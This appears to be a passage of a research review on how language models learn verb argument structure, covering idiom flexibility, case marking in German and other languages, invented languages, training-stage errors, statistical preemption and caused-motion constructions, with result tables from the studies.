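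Systems therefore seem to recognise light verbs by the particular verb and noun. This isn't a shortcut in itself, because people also have to know that inspiration can't be handed over, but it would be if a model had only memorised a list of pairs. *Still a Pain in the Neck* (2019) partly guarded against this by splitting 2,162 English sentences by verb, so that classifiers were tested on verbs they hadn't seen in training. A fuller test would also use unseen nouns. Bonial and colleagues offer some evidence that models aren't confined to memorised lists. In their exploratory experiments, both models and people could interpret a newly invented expression after seeing it used once, but only people could then reason about two such expressions in combination.

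### Can a model learn which idioms bend?

"Spill the beans" works in the passive, but "kick the bucket" doesn't. A learner could infer this from whether each idiom's parts carry meaning, or notice which forms people use. Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* using language models, which learn from text alone.

They measured flexibility by counting how often each idiom appears in a very large collection of web text in its basic form, with an inserted adverb, with an inserted adjective, in the passive, and as a noun phrase describing the action. If *p* is the share of an idiom's uses that take a given form, its flexibility is

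H = −Σ p log₂ p

summed over the five forms. An idiom that only ever appears in its basic form scores 0. One that appears in the passive 10% of the time and in its basic form otherwise scores 0.47, and the maximum is 2.32.

To measure decomposability, they compared a sentence containing an idiom, such as "How have you weathered the storm?", with a plain paraphrase. They hid each word of the idiom in turn and recorded how much this changed the similarity between BERT's representations of the two sentences. A large change means the hidden word contributes to the figurative meaning.

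Decomposable idioms were no more flexible than others. Across the 284 idioms built around a verb, the kind the theory mainly covers, the correlation between decomposability and flexibility was −0.02. Over all 527 idioms it was weakly negative, no stronger than −0.16, and the clearest negative relation came from phrases such as "off the hook", which have no verb to put in the passive. BERT's measure of decomposability is a poor stand-in for human judgement, since its best version correlated with people's ratings at only 0.24. But people's ratings didn't predict flexibility either, in the 90 idioms for which Mi and colleagues had both. "Spill the beans" and "kick the bucket" are therefore unusually clear-cut examples, and a model couldn't rely on a general rule that meaningful parts make an idiom flexible.

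The remaining possibility is exposure to text. Some idioms appear in several forms and others in hardly more than one, and a model trained to predict text should learn the difference. But the counts are flawed because the searches matched patterns of words, so a passage about someone kicking a real bucket would make "kick the bucket" look more flexible than it is.

Mi and colleagues also followed two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, through 100 stages of training, measuring how close each model's representation of an idiom came to that of its paraphrase. Frequency, predictability and decomposability all had some influence, which faded very slightly as training went on, with coefficients of about 0.001. All the sentences used idioms figuratively, so the experiment shows how models acquire an idiom's meaning but not whether they learn when that meaning doesn't apply.

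Oh and colleagues' unfinished sentences could provide the missing test. A model should predict "old" or "sick" after "He kicked the bucket because he was so". If it has learned the restriction, it should predict "angry" after "The bucket was kicked by him because he was so", but still predict endings that fit the figurative meaning after "The beans were spilled by him because he was so".

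## Languages in which word order does not settle the roles

English speakers can rarely move a noun to the front of a clause without changing its role. Speakers of German, Turkish, Japanese and many other languages have more freedom because a noun phrase carries a marker of its grammatical role wherever it stands, a system called *case marking*. English keeps a little case marking in its pronouns, so "Him she trusts" still means that she trusts him.

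### The soldier, the officer and the letter

German marks case mostly on the article. With a masculine singular noun, "der" marks the nominative (the subject), "dem" the dative (the indirect object, usually a recipient) and "den" or "einen" the accusative (the direct object). *Neural language modeling of free word order argument structure* (Rochereau, Sagot and Dupoux, 2019) is an early test of whether language models follow these markers. It uses subordinate clauses, where the German verb comes last and the noun phrases before it can change places. Each clause below follows "Er wollte uns sagen, dass" ("He wanted to tell us that").

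| German clause | First noun | Who writes | Who gets the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| der Soldat dem Offizier einen Brief schreibt | soldier | soldier | officer |
| dem Offizier der Soldat einen Brief schreibt | officer | soldier | officer |
| der Offizier dem Soldaten einen Brief schreibt | officer | officer | soldier |
| dem Soldaten der Offizier einen Brief schreibt | soldier | officer | soldier |

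All four clauses contain the same words, except for one ending on "Soldat". The first two use different word orders to describe the same event. The first and last both start with the soldier but describe opposite events. The first-noun shortcut gets the second and fourth clauses wrong, and plausibility does not help, since soldiers and officers can write to each other.

The comparison is less clean in English, because a model can correct the first-noun shortcut for passives by detecting the word "by". The German clauses contain no extra word that signals the order, so the reader has to connect each article to its noun and each noun to the verb.

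Case marks only a grammatical role, so in "Der Brief wurde geschrieben" ("The letter was written") the letter is nominative without being the agent. Case can also be ambiguous because the feminine article "die" serves for both subject and direct object, so we rely on order and plausibility to infer from "dass die Frau die Katze sieht" that the woman sees the cat. Rochereau and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using only masculine singular nouns.

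### Two subjects in one clause

The dataset is built from 50 clauses with three arguments each. Every clause has 36 grammatical versions, which combine six word orders with six ways of assigning the cases. It also has 108 ungrammatical versions that use one case twice and leave another out, as in "dass der Soldat der Offizier einen Brief schreibt", which has two subjects and no recipient. The whole collection is called a *minimal variation set*, a minimal pair extended to cover every order.

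Each grammatical sentence is paired with six ungrammatical versions that differ from it slightly. Its score is the share of those six to which a model assigns a lower probability, so guessing gives 0.5. German speakers rated how natural each sentence sounded, which gave a human score on the same scale. The models were a German BERT, its smaller relative DistilBERT, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

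| Order of the cases | People | LSTM | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative, accusative, dative | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Nominative, dative, accusative | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Dative, nominative, accusative | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Accusative, nominative, dative | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Dative, accusative, nominative | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Accusative, dative, nominative | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
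| Average | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The LSTM beat chance on average, but it scored 0.39 when the violation was a doubled nominative, so it usually preferred the sentence with two subjects to the correct one. In the German Wikipedia text it was trained on, nominatives are about twice as common as accusatives, and accusatives about eight times as common as datives. The LSTM apparently favored sentences made of common forms, even when the clause had two subjects.

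Word order hardly affected BERT's scores. It scored 0.81 on clauses that run accusative, dative, nominative, which people could barely tell from the violations. Rochereau and colleagues suspect that BERT overgeneralises, applying the rules of case to orders that Germans almost never use. This is a strange kind of error, because the test treats those orders as grammatical, while the human ratings measured naturalness. BERT and the raters both scored 0.99 on the most ordinary sentences, in which one person gives or writes something to another in the order nominative, dative, accusative.

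The test also doesn't require a model to decide who wrote, because "the soldier writes the officer a letter" and "the officer writes the soldier a letter" both count as grammatical. A model could pass by noticing that a clause contains "der" twice. A high score therefore shows that transformers can keep track of which cases a clause contains, in any order, but not that they match each case to the right participant.

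### Who is pushing whom, in six languages

ROLECUE, the source of the earlier scores on English passives, tests whether image-and-text models can identify who did the action. Abtahi and Maksud wrote sentences in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla about a person in red and a person in blue, using twelve actions such as pushing, feeding and carrying. Each event has an agent-first and a patient-first version. In Bangla, for instance, the patient-first sentence opens with the man in the blue T-shirt, but the ending "-ke" on "man" marks him as the one being pushed.

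The text-only task gives the model a sentence and asks which person performs the action. On the patient-first sentences, 22 or 24 per language, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B made no mistakes in any of the six languages. The other six models got these percentages right:

| Language | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-4-12B-it | InternVL3.5-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
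| English | 16.7 | 87.5 | 36.4 | 77.3 | 11.4 | 100 |
| German | 87.5 | 87.5 | 59.1 | 45.5 | 15.6 | 36.4 |
| Turkish | 100 | 100 | 54.5 | 36.4 | 1.4 | 100 |
| Bangla | 45.8 | 100 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Japanese | 100 | 70.8 | 100 | 95.5 | 41.8 | 100 |
| Korean | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 41.5 | 100 |

Only scores far below 50%, like Qwen3-VL-8B's in English, point to the first-noun shortcut. The score of 36.4%, which appears three times, is 8 right out of 22, and a model that guessed would score that low or lower about one time in seven. Scores near 50%, such as the three in Bangla, suggest guessing or a fixed preference for one colour.

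MiniCPM's scores need more careful interpretation because Abtahi and Maksud had to calculate them differently. They asked every question twice, swapping answers A and B. For most models they averaged the model's preferences over the two versions, but for MiniCPM they had only the final answers, so they counted an item as right only if both answers were right. Random answers would therefore score about 25%, and always choosing "A" would score 0%. MiniCPM's 1.4% in Turkish could come from always choosing the same letter or from following word order.

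### Adding the picture

Two further tasks use generated images of the same events. In the image-only task, the model identifies which person in the picture performs the action. All eight models got at least 99% right after Abtahi and Maksud dropped the chasing scenes for four models that couldn't tell who was chasing whom in a still image. In the joint task, the model judges whether a sentence shown with the picture correctly states who is acting. Half of the sentences match, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

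MiniCPM did well on many agent-first sentences in the joint task but scored only 6.8% on patient-first sentences in German, 6.0% in Turkish and 10.8% in Bangla. A preference for one answer letter would have lowered its scores in both orders, so the first-noun shortcut is the better explanation here. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 18.8% on patient-first German, which means it rejected most of the true sentences and accepted most of the false ones, as a reader who reversed the roles would. The same reversal probably explains its score of 36.4% on German text alone, though that score is ambiguous by itself.

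Other failures on the joint task have little to do with word order. InternVL3.5-8B identified the right agent in every patient-first Japanese sentence and in 99.4% of the pictures, but its accuracy was 54.5% when it had to judge whether a sentence matched a picture. It answered "yes" for 99.4% of the matching pairs and 90.3% of the mismatched ones. Accuracy rose to 87.8% when Abtahi and Maksud adjusted the threshold for "yes" using labelled examples of other actions. Six of the ten largest gaps between the separate tasks and the joint task were on agent-first sentences, where taking the first noun as the agent gives the right answer.

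Warning the models about unusual word order barely helped. On patient-first Turkish, the warning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 62.5% to 65.1%, while telling it to identify both agents before answering lowered it to 50.5%. All the instructions were in English, whatever the language of the sentence, which may have lowered the models' scores. The newest systems in the study, OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, generally scored high, though their scores varied somewhat between languages.

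### Ninety-six invented languages

Natural languages differ in far more than word order and case, so a model's scores in German and Turkish are hard to compare. To avoid this problem, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, converted about four million English sentences into representations of their meaning, then used a computer grammar to express the same meanings in 96 artificial languages. They trained three GPT-2 small models from scratch on each language.

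Each language uses one of three word orders: subject-verb-object, subject-object-verb or verb-object-subject. In half of the languages, the suffix "-ca" marks the patient, as in "Nurse holds cupca". In the other half, it marks the agent of a verb with two arguments, which linguists call an *ergative* system. The languages also differ in where they put the owner in a phrase like "Noah's dog" and in how they turn events into nouns, as English does in "John's destruction of the city". The study was mainly about how languages form these nouns.

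Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld tested 34 points of grammar with minimal pairs, and the models preferred the correct sentence 88.4% of the time. They learned the basic order of verb and arguments almost perfectly. They also learned a suffix more easily than its absence: in the languages with "-ca" on the patient, they never wrongly preferred a patient without it, but they accepted a stray suffix on the agent in about 7% of pairs. The combination of order and case affected the average over all 34 tests:

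| Word order | "-ca" on the patient | "-ca" on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, verb, object | 94.1% | 89.3% |
| Subject, object, verb | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Verb, object, subject | 86.2% | 89.0% |

Their explanation is that models benefit when simple and longer sentences begin alike. "Nurse waits" and "Nurse holds cupca" both start with an unmarked noun and a verb, whereas "Nurseca holds cup" starts with a marked noun. When the verb comes first, the advantage shifts to marking the subject.

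Some of the apparent mistakes are grammatical sentences with a different meaning. In the languages where the verb comes first and the owner follows the possession, "Chases rabbitca dog noahge" means that Noah's dog chases the rabbit ("-ge" marks the owner). To test the order of owner and possession, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld swapped the last two words, giving "Chases rabbitca noahge dog", and counted this as the wrong sentence. But "noahge" now follows "rabbitca", so the sentence can mean that the dog chases Noah's rabbit. Accuracy on this test was 76.0% in these languages when "-ca" marked the patient, against 100% in all the subject-verb-object languages. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld rightly decline to call a preference for the swapped sentence a simple mistake.

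They could detect such cases by checking whether the grammar allowed any analysis of each "wrong" sentence. The same check exposes real errors. "Lawyer witness attackca sees claims" means that the lawyer claims that the witness sees the attack. Changing "witness" to "witnessge" makes two neighbouring words look like "the witness's attack", but the sentence no longer has a grammatical reading. In languages of this type, the models chose correctly 39.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% in subject-verb-object languages, where the verb stands between the two nouns. Only 12% of the wrong sentences had any analysis under the grammar. The models had favoured a familiar pair of neighbouring words over the structure of the clause, much as in the inference tests built on shared sequences of words.

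The study can't show whether models use case to work out roles. Each invented language has a fixed word order, so a model could always find the agent by position, without using the case marker "-ca".

### Reliance on order, or too little text?

When a model misinterprets a patient-first sentence in Bangla, it may be following word order, or it may have had too little Bangla training data to learn what "-ke" means. The most direct way to separate these explanations is to train models on the same set of sentences, changing only the word order and case marking. *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages* (Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel, 2021) did this for translation.

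They rewrote the English side of an English–French collection of parliamentary debates in several versions. One version had a fixed word order, another put subject, verb and object in random order, and others added case endings to the random order. They tested ordinary text and reversible sentences such as "The president thanks the minister", where word order in the French translation shows who thanks whom. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the word order of a transformer's translation matches that of the correct one after training on 1.9 million sentence pairs.

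| Version of English | Ordinary text | Reversible sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order (average of four) | 84.5 | 97.6 |
| Random order, no case | 84.2 | 74.1 |
| Random order, endings that only sometimes identify the role | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| Random order, endings that always identify the role | 84.4 | 98.1 |

On ordinary text, removing all the grammatical evidence about roles barely hurt the transformer's performance, because the words themselves usually indicate the roles. On the reversible sentences, it did as well with free word order and clear endings as with fixed order, so it had no lasting bias toward fixed order.

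The model did worse on free word order when it had less training text. At 100,000 sentence pairs, the versions with free order and case fell far behind fixed order on the reversible sentences, and at 10,000, case endings made the translations worse. Case alone did not cause the difficulty, because fixed order with endings was easier to learn than free order with endings. These are small translation models from 2021, so the quantities won't carry over to current systems, but the experimental design would.

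It also shows that both explanations can be true. A model trained on little text in a language may rely on word order because it hasn't yet learned the endings, just as the small English models went through a stage of matching the verb to the nearest noun. The question then is whether more text in that language removes the errors.

Invented variants of English have limits as controls. *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking* (2026) points out that case-rich languages often put subject and object side by side, where endings matter most, so a corpus built from English may offer less evidence about case than a natural one. Bisazza and colleagues also chose the word order at random, while speakers of real languages choose it partly for emphasis or to continue a topic. Splitting words into tokens may also obscure the case endings. Lukauskas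 (2026), in *Lost in Compression*, found that the same passages took 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tokens in nine other languages as in English.

When a model can't be retrained, agent-first sentences are the practical control. A model that fails in both orders probably doesn't know the language well enough, while one that succeeds on agent-first sentences but scores far below chance on patient-first ones is following word order. Comparing languages also helps. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got every patient-first Bangla sentence right in the text-only task but struggled with German. German surely has far more text online than Bangla, so a lack of German training text is unlikely to be the cause.

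## What models learn about verbs and their arguments during training

Models make some errors only during part of training. For example, early in training the small English models matched each verb to the nearest noun. The developers of some open models save copies of the network, known as *checkpoints*, throughout training. Researchers can test every checkpoint on the same sentences to see what a model learns first about verbs and which early mistakes it keeps.

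### Verb by verb or class by class

The recipient can follow "to" with both "give" and "sell", but with "go", a destination follows "to". Researchers who study children disagree about how learners come to know this. On the *exemplar-first* account, children store particular sentences with "give" and "sell" and only gradually notice what the two verbs share. On the *abstraction-first* account, they form a general class of giving verbs early and learn the details of how each verb is used later.

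Evidence from children supports both accounts, as Jian and Manning explain in *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026). Young children can use sentence structure to interpret a verb they have never heard, and they make errors such as "you can't happy me", which extend a pattern to a word that doesn't allow it. But they also tend to use a verb only with the nouns and sentence types they have heard it with.

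For a language model, the two accounts make opposite predictions:

| Account | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar-first | Predictions after "give" and "sell" drift apart, each in its own way | Verbs of giving come to resemble one another |
| Abstraction-first | Predictions after "give" and "sell" change together, and away from those after "go" | "Give" and "sell" develop their own preferences |

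A model could handle "give" well by remembering common word sequences, but it would need some general class of verbs to apply what it knows about argument structure to a verb it has barely seen.

### Giving verbs part from motion verbs

Jian and Manning followed GPT-2 small through 450 checkpoints and 400,000 training steps. They used four classes of verb:

| Class | Examples | Verbs | What follows the preposition |
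|---|---|---|---|
| Giving | give, sell, grant | 35 | A recipient, after "to" |
| Motion | go, walk, flee | 36 | A destination, after "to" |
| Reciprocal | speak, meet, talk | 16 | The other participant, after "with" |
| Spray-load | spray, load, smear | 16 | A substance, after "with" |

At each checkpoint, Jian and Manning gave the model the beginnings of real sentences, such as "Toby accordingly goes to the", and recorded the probability of every possible next word. They averaged these probabilities over all sentences with the same verb. They compared only verb classes that share a preposition, so the last two words before the predicted word were "to the" for both "give" and "go". A model that used only those two words would predict the same thing after either verb.

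To compare two verbs, they used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a distance between two sets of probabilities P and Q:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

Here H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. If a model put all its probability on "public" after "give … to the" and all of it on "airport" after "go to the", P and Q would each have an entropy of 0 and their average an entropy of 1 bit, so the distance would be 1 bit, the maximum. Identical predictions have a distance of 0.

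A rising distance between verbs of the same class means that the model is learning patterns specific to individual verbs. To detect learning about the class, Jian and Manning tested statistically whether each verb was reliably closer to verbs in its own class than to verbs in the other class.

Giving verbs separated from motion verbs about 50 steps before verbs within each class began to diverge. Reciprocal verbs separated from spray-load verbs at the same time as verbs within each class began to diverge. In both comparisons, the gap between the classes peaked by step 3,000, while verbs within a class kept diverging until the end of training.

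Relative clauses gave a similar result. In "The person that they sold the land to", the person is the recipient of the sale, so no noun phrase should follow "to". In "The person thinks that they sold the land to", the recipient is still missing, so one should follow. A model that distinguishes the two has linked "person" to a role in a later clause. GPT-2 learned this distinction for many verbs at once, but learned it around step 950 for reciprocal verbs and around step 1,900 for giving verbs. So what it learned applied to more than one verb but was not a rule for all relative clauses. The classes also use different prepositions, which might explain the delay.

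### Memorisers that look abstract

To check whether the training text alone produced this order, Jian and Manning built a simple baseline that counted which words occurred after each verb. In the baseline, individual verbs diverged before the classes separated, the reverse of GPT-2, so they concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, dispute this inference. They simulated learners that only memorise. Each learner keeps separate counts for each verb, and nothing it learns about "give" affects "sell". It estimates the probability of a word *t* after a verb as

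P(t) = (count of t + k) ÷ (n + kV)

where *n* is the number of words seen after that verb, *V* is the size of the vocabulary, and *k* sets how cautious the learner is. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and the learner has seen ten words after "give", one of which was "family". With k = 0.01, "family" gets a probability of 1.01/20, about 5%. With k = 1, it gets 2/1,010, about 0.2%, because the learner waits for more evidence before it moves away from treating all words alike.

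They then applied Jian and Manning's two tests to 71 imaginary verbs in two classes:

| Caution (k) | Class difference appears first | Verb differences appear first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

(The remaining runs were ties or showed no clear onset.) A cautious memoriser therefore appears to learn abstractions first, although it has no classes. This happens because the two tests use different criteria. The class test depends only on which distances are larger, so distances of 0.001 and 0.002 can pass it if the difference is consistent. The test for individual verbs requires an average distance above 0.01, which a cautious learner takes longer to reach.

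Another problem is that GPT-2 could separate giving verbs from motion verbs by whether a noun or a verb comes before "to" in these sentences. A giving verb usually has an object there, as in "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the", while a motion verb usually doesn't. When Houghton and Kapatsinski checked the starting state of a real model, they used one frame ("They … to the") for every verb, because different frames would separate the classes by themselves.

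The order in which differences appear can't show whether a model forms classes. Unseen combinations are a better test, because a model that only memorises has no basis for judging them. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained 100 tiny transformers on an invented language. Every sentence in it contains a word from each of four groups, in the order M, N, P, Q, and particular sets of P words go only with particular sets of Q words.

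Partway through training, one model ranked all 40 Q words at the top after a certain kind of beginning, although the grammar allowed only ten of them there. The other 30 were mixed in with the correct ten, and some ranked above them. The model had never seen those 30 words or any N or P word in that position, yet no N or P word ranked as high. A learner that stored each word's neighbours separately would treat all unseen words alike, so the network must have formed a general group of Q words. With more training, the models narrowed their predictions to the correct sets.

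This is better evidence for early abstraction than the GPT-2 result, but these networks had one layer, one attention head and only four numbers to represent each word. They may have been too small to store anything but broad groups at first. The words also had no meanings, so nothing in the language corresponded to a giver or a recipient.

Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that it makes sense to ask whether a neural network learns about individual verbs or about verb classes. "Give" is distinctive partly because of what it shares with "sell" but not with "go", so learning about the verb already involves learning about its class.

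### Errors that form early and persist

Early learning can also go wrong. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained OPT, a model design from Meta, on 100 million words of text and tested it repeatedly on BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. BLiMP has 67 categories with 1,000 pairs each, and every pair contains a good sentence and a bad one. The measure was *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word, so a lower value means the model finds a sentence more likely. Manna and colleagues compared the average gap between good and bad sentences early and late in training:

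| Early in training | Late in training | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Good sentences favoured | Good sentences favoured | 34 |
| Bad sentences favoured | Good sentences favoured | 9 |
| Bad sentences favoured | Bad sentences favoured | 24 |
| Good sentences favoured | Bad sentences favoured | 0 |

In more than a third of the categories, then, the model started with the wrong preference and still had it at the end. Manna and colleagues suspect that misleading pairs of neighbouring words are responsible. One of their examples is a contrast in argument structure:

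- Good: *Patrick is irritating to talk to.*
- Bad: *Patrick is about to talk to.*

In the good sentence, somebody talks to Patrick, while in the bad one Patrick does the talking and the listener is missing. To prefer the good sentence, a model has to connect "irritating" with the gap after the last "to", four words later.

A model that predicts each word only from the one before it would instead strongly prefer the bad sentence. In a large corpus of American English, "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating", while "to" is only about three times as likely after "irritating" as after "about". When Manna and colleagues calculated perplexity from pairs of adjacent words alone, they got 1,351.2 for the good sentence and 96.1 for the bad one.

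One proposal is that a transformer relies mostly on word pairs early in training because, as Michaelov and Arnett also suggest, it learns short sequences before long ones. If the word pairs favour the wrong sentence at that stage, the model learns to prefer it, and the correction comes late and slowly.

Manna and colleagues judged 14 of the 24 categories with lasting errors to be fair tests of this idea, and it fitted 12 of them. They also judged 30 of the 34 consistently correct categories to be fair tests, and it fitted all 30. This weakens the benchmark as evidence that models know grammar, because a model can score well without working out any structure if word pairs already favour the good sentence. Manna and colleagues think word pairs do favour it in both of BLiMP's main passive categories.

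The researchers made these counts using their own judgement, supported by some corpus frequencies. They had not yet built a word-pair model and run it on the whole benchmark, which would be a much stricter test, because it's easy to find a word pair that explains a result after seeing it.

BLiMP has nine categories that deal directly with which arguments a verb takes, and the model ended up preferring the wrong sentences in four of them. Manna and colleagues excluded all four because the sentences were badly matched. One pair sets "Robert has saluted" against "Robert has gone to", which is wrong because it lacks a destination. But "gone to" is much more common than "saluted", with a word-pair perplexity of 83.8 against 5,112.0. The benchmark could have used a rarer verb in the bad sentence, so this failure is weak evidence of what the model knows about "salute". The difference in frequency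 between "irritating" and "about" is another matter, because adjectives like "irritating" are less common than expressions like "about to" across the language.

"Stuck" may also be too strong. Nine categories recovered, on average around step 20,000 of 30,800, and the list of lasting errors includes one that Manna and colleagues describe as correcting itself. Their model did worse overall than GPT-2, which had trained on much more text and did fairly well on the benchmark. The results are good evidence that local word sequences can cause an error that lasts through a training run of 100 million words, but they don't show that the error would survive a run thousands of times longer.

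### How a model learns what not to say

A learner that forms broad classes may instead extend a pattern too far. English speakers accept both "She gave the books to the library" and "She gave the library the books". With "donate", most accept only "She donated the books to the library". Nobody tells a child that "She donated the library the books" is wrong, and a language model trained on ordinary text rarely gets such corrections either.

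Linguists have two main explanations for how people learn which sentence patterns a verb doesn't allow. According to *entrenchment*, hearing "donate" often, in any kind of sentence, makes new uses of it sound odd. According to *statistical preemption*, people learn to avoid one form by hearing another used in its place. Each time somebody says "donated the books to the library" where "donated the library the books" would have worked equally well, the learner has a little more reason to think the second form isn't used.

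Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested both explanations on 14 models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each of 120 verbs they measured how much more surprising the unusual form was than the usual one:

ΔS = average surprisal per word (unusual form) − average surprisal per word (usual form)

For Llama 2 7B, ΔS averaged 2.41 bits for verbs like "donate" that strongly favour one form, 1.12 for verbs with a weaker preference, and 0.33 for verbs like "give" that allow both forms. Across 80 verbs, ΔS correlated with human preferences at 0.79.

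To separate entrenchment from preemption, Guo and colleagues compared 20 verbs that have a clear rival form with 20 that don't. "Swim" is in the second group because English has several ways to express making somebody swim, and none dominates. The two groups were about equally frequent overall, so entrenchment predicts similar values of ΔS for both. In Llama 2 7B, ΔS averaged 2.36 for verbs with a clear rival and 0.91 for verbs without one, as preemption predicts.

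These results are correlational, so a further experiment fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on sentences altered to change how often ten verbs appeared in each form. The training was repeated five times from different random starting points. ΔS was about 0.9 before fine-tuning.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Change in ΔS |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
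| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Ten other verbs, balanced text | +0.03 |

This is direct evidence that the frequency of a rival form changes how acceptable a model finds the alternative. Guo and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the usual form has a special inhibiting effect, because adding more of it mattered more than adding more of the unusual form. But GPT-2 had already seen the usual form far more often, so adding more of it reinforced the earlier training, while adding the unusual form worked against it. They concede that they can't rule out this explanation. It's also puzzling that "balanced" text had no effect on the ten control verbs while equal frequencies shifted the others.

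The experiment used one small model and 20 verbs, and fine-tuning a trained model differs from learning a verb for the first time. Still, the result explains how a model can acquire a restriction on a verb from word sequences alone. That restriction concerns only how the verb expresses its arguments. A model can assign a very low probability to "She donated the library the books" and still identify the library as the recipient, as a human reader does.

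### Foam and cappuccino

Sometimes a sentence gives a verb arguments it doesn't normally take. "Sneeze" usually has one argument, the person sneezing. "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino" adds two more, the foam that moves and the path it takes. Dictionaries don't list a sense of "sneeze" that means moving something, yet English speakers understand at once that the sneeze moved the foam.

*Construction grammar*, a family of linguistic theories, explains this by giving meaning to the sentence pattern itself. A subject, a verb, an object and a path together mean that somebody causes something to move along that path. Linguists call this the *caused-motion construction*. It is one of several *argument structure constructions*, patterns that supply arguments and roles of their own. Others include "Chris threw Linda the pencil", which means a transfer, and "Nancy sliced the tire open", which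 means a change of state. (Idioms like "kick the bucket" also have a meaning of their own, but their words are mostly fixed.)

The foam sentence is hard to translate for the same reason. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) reports that DeepL's German and Italian translations did not make clear that the foam left the cup. Its Russian translation conveyed the motion but not that a sneeze caused it.

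### Do models group sentences by verb or by construction?

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, adapted an experiment in which people sorted 16 sentences by meaning. (This is not the Li whose team trained a role labeller.) The sentences combined four verbs with four constructions, and on average people's piles were closer to a grouping by construction than by verb. Among Chinese learners of English, beginners sorted by verb and advanced learners by construction.

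Li and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million to 30 billion tokens. For each version, they averaged the representations of the words in each sentence and used a program to sort the sentences into four groups by similarity. Only the version trained on 1 million tokens grouped sentences mainly by verb. Versions trained on 10 million tokens or more grouped them by construction, and did so more strongly with more training text.

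This need not contradict Jian and Manning, whose model learned verb classes before individual verbs, because the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues compared a verb's identity with the pattern around it, while Jian and Manning compared verbs that share a pattern.

Grouping by construction also doesn't prove that a model has grasped the roles. The four constructions differ in their sequence of word classes, and models can pick up on such sequences, as Shaib and colleagues found. Li and colleagues therefore tried nonsense sentences such as "She traded her the epicenter". The representation of "traded" there was closer to that of "gave" than to those of "made", "put" or "took". The pattern seems to have added the idea of a transfer. But "gave" usually appears in this pattern, so its representation may encode the surrounding grammar as well as the verb's meaning. Li and colleagues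 acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two.

Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, raise a more general worry that linguists test models only on constructions they already believe exist, so the tests can't reveal distinctions that a model makes and speakers don't. They collected 100 sentences of each of five ordinary types, such as passives, and looked for further divisions within each type.

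Researchers invented names such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction", gave GPT-4 a name and one example, and asked it which three of six sentences matched. GPT-4's groupings were 90–95% consistent, whatever the name or example. It regularly separated "All tropical cyclones are driven by high heat content waters" from a sentence about women's wishes that begins "Pressure for change is driven by", although both are plain passives. For Pythia 1.4B, a program split each set of 100 sentences in two according to the model's representations. A classifier then learned to tell the halves apart, scoring 0.93 to 0.99, which was higher than for the real constructions.

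The Pythia result tells us less about the model than the title suggests. The program split the representations in two by drawing a boundary through them, so a classifier given the same representations will nearly always find that boundary again. Any set of numbers split this way would give a high score. The result does show that a high score can confirm an unjustified division, which is the confirmation bias Dunn and Eida warn about. GPT-4's consistency is more interesting, but it may reflect topic or style. Dunn and Eida's warning applies less to Li and colleagues, who chose their four constructions before looking at any model.

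### Is the foam moving?

A better test of whether a model understands a construction is to ask it what happened in the sentence. Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for Rare Linguistic Phenomena*, collected 765 real caused-motion sentences from Reddit, including "I laughed myself onto the floor". They asked a model whether the object in each sentence was moving, then replaced the verb with the right form of "throw" and asked again. Thrown objects move, so a model that answers "no" for the original sentence and "yes" for the changed one has relied on the verb and missed the motion that the construction adds.

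The table gives percentages of sentences. I calculated the last column by leaving out the sentences for which the model answered "no" even with "throw".

| Model | "Yes" both times | "No", then "yes" with "throw" | "No" with "throw" | Motion recognised, of the sentences left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (instruction-tuned) | 69.8 | 12.1 | 18.1 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 57.1 | 11.2 | 31.7 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.2 | 10.7 | 46.1 | 80 |
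| Gemini Pro | 43.4 | 12.7 | 43.9 | 77 |

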